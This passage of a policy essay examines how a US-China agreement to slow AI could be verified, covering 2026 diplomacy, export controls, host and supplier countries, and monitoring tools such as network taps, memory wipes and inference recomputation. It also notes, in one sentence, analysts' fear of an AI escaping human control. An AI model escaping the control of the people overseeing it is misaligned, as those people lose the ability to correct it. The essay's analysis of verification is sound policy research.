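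**Exemption** has a precedent in nuclear inspections. The standard agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection to fuel military submarines, as long as it does not use the material for bombs. This works only if the state can be held to that promise afterward, which would be harder for a training run, which leaves nothing to count, than for nuclear fuel, which inspectors can count again when it comes back.

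**Separation** would put military work in a few dedicated buildings with a fixed number of chips. Inspectors could stay outside, count the chips going in, and check that the power supply was no larger than those chips needed. How well this works depends on the treaty's cap. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, both countries' armed forces could keep several 1,000-chip sites that inspectors never enter. But a site that size could reach MIRI's cap in under two weeks, so under that cap someone would have to check what the chips were doing.

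Special inspections could borrow from arms control. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors could similarly count the chips in a military data center without using the computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets a host cover sensitive displays, log off computers and admit inspectors only to rooms chosen at random. Logging off the computers in a chemical plant usually hides little that inspectors want to see, but in a data center it would hide most of the evidence, because the computers are what they are there to inspect.

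The United States also has a record of limiting what it agrees to. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress attached the same condition to an AI treaty, China would presumably demand it too, and the most suspicious sites would be the first closed to inspectors.

Separation with a strict limit on chips looks like the most realistic of the three options, provided the limit is high. Each military would have to reveal how much computing power it has, which is a real concession, but not what it uses the chips for.

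### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The year's diplomacy on AI began in May, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials welcomed the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That prospect also gives China good reason to say little in them.

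Amodei's essay of September 12 made the subject more contentious. Besides proposing a slowdown, he asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials and commentators responded mainly to these requests. On September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for everyone to work together on AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News.

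Three Chinese experts gave fuller answers in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article republished by People's Daily. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while "explicitly seeking to widen the US technological lead over China". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company gains status and a higher valuation when people see it as "strategic infrastructure".

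Xiang's point is the strongest of the three, because it would hold even if Amodei's motives were pure. But these replies concern chip restrictions and Anthropic's interests, so they don't show whether China would accept inspections under an agreement that treated both countries alike.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that Chinese and US officials had discussed AI again during trade talks shortly before the next summit. Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced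 no major breakthroughs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

The two governments' texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for AI. The American text calls it "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text simply calls it AI. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter for a treaty that, like MIRI's draft, gives superintelligence a narrow legal definition.

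EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on November 12 that the two governments also planned to share their best methods for testing advanced models. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

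Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

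The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account in China Military does not mention this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how human control would work.

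It extends an understanding that Xi and Joe Biden reached in Lima in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as a first for the two countries, after months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks. Neither understanding included a way to verify it, which would be very difficult because an inspector would have to see how commanders use their software in a crisis.

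None of these announcements slows AI development, because none limits training runs, chips or capabilities. Neither government promised to declare its data centers or gave the other a right to visit them. The incident channel depends on each side choosing to report its own accidents. It could still lead to a useful dialogue, and the officials who run it may one day negotiate something stricter, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had begun.

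### Is a shared danger enough?

The argument for accepting inspectors is that preventing an AI catastrophe matters more to both countries than protecting trade secrets. Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that an AI that escaped human control could devastate both countries, and that terrorists could use AI against either. The AI Frontiers essay on whole-lab inspection adds that many of the trade secrets will leak anyway.

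How persuasive this is depends on how large a government thinks the danger is, and two governments could both sincerely say that AI must stay under human control while disagreeing about that. One senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent. Suppose an agreement with full access would halve the risk. For a government that believed this figure, the agreement would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, which would justify giving up almost any commercial secret. A government that put the risk at 0.1 percent would see a cut of only 0.05 percentage points and might reasonably care more about espionage.

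Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, a view that leaves little room for an outcome in which neither country wins. The analysts ABC News interviewed expected modest steps rather than substantial cooperation soon.

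There are several arguments that a slowdown would give China an advantage. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Leavy says China already leads in these, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Leavy argues that inspectors and release tests would suit companies that control access to their models, so American open-weight developers would fall further behind and other countries would build on Chinese technology.

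This is a serious objection to rules that bind only American companies. It is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, because Chinese developers would face the same tests and would have more to lose from restrictions on open weights. Xiao makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models, so each side can find a reason to think the plan favors the other.

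A more general worry is that China would sign and then cheat. Inspections are meant to address this, but a skeptic who expects cheating may also refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. Without mutual inspections, no treaty can offer the reassurance the skeptic wants. Amodei avoids part of this problem by making the global step depend on how well governments can verify compliance.

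Even if both countries complied fully, the choice of limit would determine which one gives up more. The comparison below uses 14 million H100-equivalents for the United States and ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million for China.

| Limit | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP per training run | The chance to use its extra chips for larger runs | Larger runs too, but its chips together could reach the cap in four days |
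| A freeze on each country's chips | Further growth, while keeping a lead of five to one | Any chance of catching up |
| The same number of chips for each | Four fifths of its chips, if the limit is China's present total | Only further growth |

A cap on training runs removes part of the American advantage, while a freeze on chips makes it permanent. Each government would probably favor the limit that sets it back less and call that limit fair. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that an agreement that fixes an inequality in place may not last. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934.

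### Export controls and the chip count

An agreement needs a reliable count of China's chips, and American export controls give China reasons not to provide one. Smuggled chips may account for about a third of the AI compute in China. If their owners declared them with serial numbers, American investigators could trace each chip to the company that sold it, close that smuggling route, and use the evidence to support new sanctions.

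A treaty could forbid using declarations to enforce export controls. The United States could then act against smugglers only if it proved that it had found them some other way. Prosecutors working on cases such as Megaspeed would dislike this, but a count that left out smuggled chips would be of little use.

Export controls also push Chinese companies toward Huawei's chips, which are harder for outsiders to count. Amodei's request to restrict remote access could also make monitoring harder. When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, the host government can let inspectors in. If they can no longer rent those chips, they will have more reason to build data centers in China, where only the Chinese government can let inspectors in.

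Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that Beijing's question is, if the United States wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She added that neither country wants to depend on a technology the other can control. China's commerce ministry has accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly", People's Daily reports. In the same statement, the ministry offered constructive talks on the basis of equality and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

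Supporters of controls reasonably answer that if China has fewer chips, it can gain less by cheating, and American companies can slow down with less fear of being overtaken. Amodei expects his measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. A government with a safe lead might risk an agreement that it would refuse in a close race. The controls also give the United States something to trade, because China would have little reason to make concessions for chips that it could buy freely.

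The United States can bargain with its export controls only if it is willing to lift them. A promise of permanent restrictions gives China nothing in return for cooperating. By May 2026, the United States had eased controls on some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, while keeping them on the most advanced ones, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. So both governments are willing to use export controls in trade deals.

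Under an AI agreement, the United States might allow China to buy 100,000 H100-equivalents if they go to a registered Chinese data center and China declares an equal number of existing chips. The sale would add less than 4 percent to China's compute, and the verifier would know where 200,000 chips were. If China later expelled the inspectors, however, it would keep the new chips. The United States could limit that loss by delivering the chips in small batches and making each batch depend on the previous declaration.

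### Countries that host chips or make them

An agreement between the United States and China alone would not open every important data center to inspection. Epoch AI's figures put about 18 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 outside both countries. That is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China owns, smuggles or rents. If the countries that host this compute stayed out of the agreement, a company could move a forbidden training run to one of them without having to hide any chips.

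Even if an American cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia, Malaysia decides which foreign officials may work there. The United States can make inspections a condition of selling the chips, and Nvidia already plans to check some foreign customers' sites. China would want the same access for its own inspectors, since it could hardly rely on an American company's reports. A host country that wants investment from both might agree, or it might try to attract business by promising little scrutiny.

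Chip production gives a few other countries even more influence. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. MIRI's draft would deny chips and chipmaking machines to states that refuse to join, but this threat depends on these suppliers' willingness to turn customers away. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted some sales to China since 2023, at a cost to their own companies.

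Taiwan is the most awkward case. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, so a count that starts at the factory has to start in Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would resist any treaty text that treated it as a state. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi again pressed Trump on the issue. An agreement could avoid the question of status the way nuclear inspections do. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. But a crisis over Taiwan could still stop inspections at the factories that matter most. In 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan.

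Host and supplier countries, such as Malaysia and the Netherlands, will also want a say in the rules. MIRI's draft gives the initial seats on its Executive Council to the United States and China alone, so the other countries would have to admit inspectors without a vote on what the inspectors look for. Speaking for China, Guo said on September 28 that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), though he also welcomed direct talks with Washington. Trump rejects global regulation. The two governments could begin with a bilateral agreement and bring in the main hosts and suppliers through separate contracts, which would let those countries bargain over inspection rights, access to chips and protection for their own data.

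## How soon could such a regime be working?

Inspectors could start counting chips within months of an agreement. Devices that check what the chips are calculating would probably take a few years of serious work, because most exist only as designs or small test setups. Usage meters and licences built into chips are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s. An agreement could therefore start with crude rules and refine them as the tools improve, but researchers disagree about whether governments should sign before those tools exist.

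### What is ready

| Readiness | Methods | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Declarations, inspectors, seals, cameras, satellites, interviews, whistleblower programs | Trained staff and rights of entry |
| Usable after engineering work | Power sensors, network taps, recomputation of inference, location checks | Devices that have withstood expert attacks |
| Dependent on new chips or unsolved research | Usage meters, licences, proof of how a developer trained a model | New chips in most data centers, or methods that a state can't fool |

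In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference among the things that states could already verify or would soon be able to. A month later, however, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about data center computations. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which algorithms improve fast, developers can train across many small sites, and the rules cover even secret military uses of AI.

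*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports the more cautious view. Most of the mechanisms it rates as feasible help with monitoring or administrative controls, but the ones a treaty needs most, such as usage meters, proof of training and off-switches, were still at the research stage in April 2026. Ratings like these also cover only part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which could take longer to overcome than the engineering ones.

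### Estimates of time and cost

Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce and install monitoring devices outside the chips in "as little as several months". Such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older chip factory. A complete system would take longer, because it also needs constant monitoring of the hardware and a neutral data center for confidential checks. Harack and colleagues expect states could verify rules on data center computations within a few years, and rate this as achievable after five years of serious effort.

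These figures describe what a determined effort could achieve, not what is forecast to happen. The five years would begin only once that effort started. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. They also leave open how much the version with network taps would cost and how long it would take to install widely.

New features inside AI chips would take several more years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Work started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on the estimate cited earlier for usage meters.

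Baker and colleagues summarize what states could verify but do not say when. They say confidence in verification depends on solving several problems, including detecting invented training histories, predicting how much power a declared job should use, and building small computing clusters that both sides can secure. They consider only large-scale use of chips, so a strict cap would need further progress.

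Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for a US-China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He expects it to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, or $9 million to $90 million for a site like Google's in Omaha, which cost about $9 billion. Nobody has built a full system, so the real cost could be quite different.

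### The pilots of 2026

Since mid-2025, researchers have made progress mainly on separate parts of a monitoring regime. Kimpson tested a power sensor on one chip, and Cankaya and colleagues designed and simulated the gateway for recording a data center's traffic. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system for proving cryptographically that a particular model produced an answer. FlashProve could eventually reduce the need for a sealed facility, at least for checking inference.

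Two companies are now testing how such parts work on real servers, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot should show whether the parts work together, but only on a small scale, since a rack usually holds a few dozen chips.

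Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is an important improvement on most earlier tests, in which researchers designed the attacks on their own detectors. Amodo's account gives no results yet for either project.

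There is an early result for one component, the memory wipe. A hidden training run has to store its unfinished model somewhere. If the operator must erase each rack's memory every day, then to save the model they must first send it out past the network taps. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes how to check the erasure. The verifier sends the operator random numbers to write to memory, then asks for them back. The operator can return them all only if the numbers have filled the memory, leaving no room for anything else.

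Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes. Its first test reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold about 100 copies of a one-terabyte model. If racks were wiped daily, a 24-hour wipe would leave no time for useful work, while a 45-minute wipe would use 3 percent of the day. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might make wipes faster and more complete.

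The field is still small. About 40 independent researchers and representatives of companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits attended a two-day workshop in Berkeley, California, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. They mostly agreed on a first system to build. Much like the one Cankaya describes, it would add monitoring devices to existing data centers and use a separate facility to check declared work.

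The workshop produced plans but no test results. Participants found the field short of money and engineers, and thought that mainland China had almost no researchers working on verification for an AI treaty. China would therefore have to examine equipment that its own experts had not helped design, which could delay an agreement even if the equipment worked.

Interest is growing, at least in the United States. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

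### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages. They expect states to register the largest clusters first and the smallest only in the second year. The monitoring tools could also be introduced in stages, with each stage adding those that are ready.

| Stage | What inspectors could verify | What each side would have to trust meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, visits, seals and cameras | The number of chips at large declared sites, and that idle chips stay off | What the running chips calculate |
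| Power meters and network taps | Whether power use looks like inference, and that nobody alters the records of outgoing data | That the records describe the real work, and that no small training run is hidden in it |
| Recomputation of inference | That the declared models produced the answers | That any permitted training followed the rules |
| Checks on training | The data, methods and compute of declared training runs | That no forbidden research takes place elsewhere |

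At every stage, each side would also have to trust that the other has no large hidden stock of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the AI Futures Project would reduce the risk of hidden chips from the start. The two governments would tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, send auditors to check, and trace existing chips through sales records. The project estimates that this could find 98.5 percent of them. Companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000. A developer with all of them could repeat Grok 4's training in about seven weeks.

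**Declarations and inspectors.** The first stage would be costly if the agreement had a low cap. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centers. Better verification tools would let them restart. The MIRI draft's rule on unverifiable chips would have much the same effect.

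About 16 million H100-equivalents were in service at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour each, switching them all off would waste about $770 million worth of computing a day. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, the initial verification hardware would cost less than the computing lost in two weeks of such a shutdown.

A high cap would avoid most of this cost, because slow cabling between small groups of chips would hinder frontier-sized runs while letting ordinary inference continue. Under MIRI's post-training cap, even one such group could break the rules, so the chips would have to stay off until there was a way to check their work. Whole-lab inspection could allow some chips to restart sooner, but it would expose more secrets.

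**Meters and taps.** The second stage would let operators restart more chips, but its main benefit might be the record that taps create. The operator can't change this record afterward, even if the sealed facility for checking it isn't ready yet. A state that cheated in the first year would have to worry that inspectors might examine that year's records in the third. This works only if the operator keeps the data and the agreement treats a missing record as a breach.

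**Recomputation.** Inspectors could start checking inference sooner than training. Plan A recommends this order, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into checking inference. Inference checks would support a complete pause on training. To allow some training, such as runs below an agreed number of FLOP, inspectors would also need the harder checks on training. If nobody developed those, governments that wanted to end a pause gradually might have to choose between continuing it and allowing training they couldn't verify.

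### Sign first or build the tools first?

The best argument for building the tools first is that a government takes a serious risk if it slows down without being able to check whether its rival has too. If the rival cheats, the government may lose its lead and not find out until it is too late. Even if the rival is honest, weak evidence can lead to false accusations that ruin the agreement.

The history of nuclear arms control suggests that verification could take years to set up. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they would respect the limit, but the American government later accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based on uncertain estimates from seismographs. In 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The treaty came into force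 in 1990, 16 years after they signed it. Amodo cites the experiment as an inspiration for work on AI.

Tested tools would also make an agreement cheaper, since fewer data centers would have to shut down. But the tools might not be enough to bring about an agreement. The Berkeley participants disagreed about how much a tested system would change political leaders' decisions.

Those who favor signing first argue that waiting makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread, the chip supply chain to become less concentrated, and AI to speed up its own development. If the stock of chips tripled again in a year, the same 1.5 percent gap would amount to 900,000 H100-equivalents instead of 300,000. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, the missing chips could do nine times as much as before.

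There may not be time to wait for the best tools. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a system that needs five more years of work would be ready three years too late. Some independent experts cited by Scher and colleagues give dates as late as 2033, which would leave enough time.

An agreement could also provide what the field lacks, including public money, access to working data centers and Chinese engineers. The AI Frontiers essay on whole-lab inspection argues that the two countries could begin with people and existing company records.

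Another nuclear example gives each side some support. The first American Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space, went into orbit about a week after the 1963 treaty banning tests there came into force. Governments agreed on the ban before the satellites were working, but the United States had started developing them four years earlier.

The case for signing first is stronger for a high cap or a complete halt, because inspectors can do much of the verification by counting chips, limiting connections and making sure idle chips stay off. It is weaker for a low cap that leaves data centers running. In either case, developing the tools now costs little compared with shutting down data centers later.

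Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Scher and colleagues warn that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. Both may be right, because Chinese companies could catch up by copying American methods but would find it harder to pull ahead.

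The United States could avoid much of this risk by installing meters and taps before it limits training. American companies would learn what the equipment costs and how often it fails, and Chinese engineers could examine the designs, all before either country gave up any AI development.
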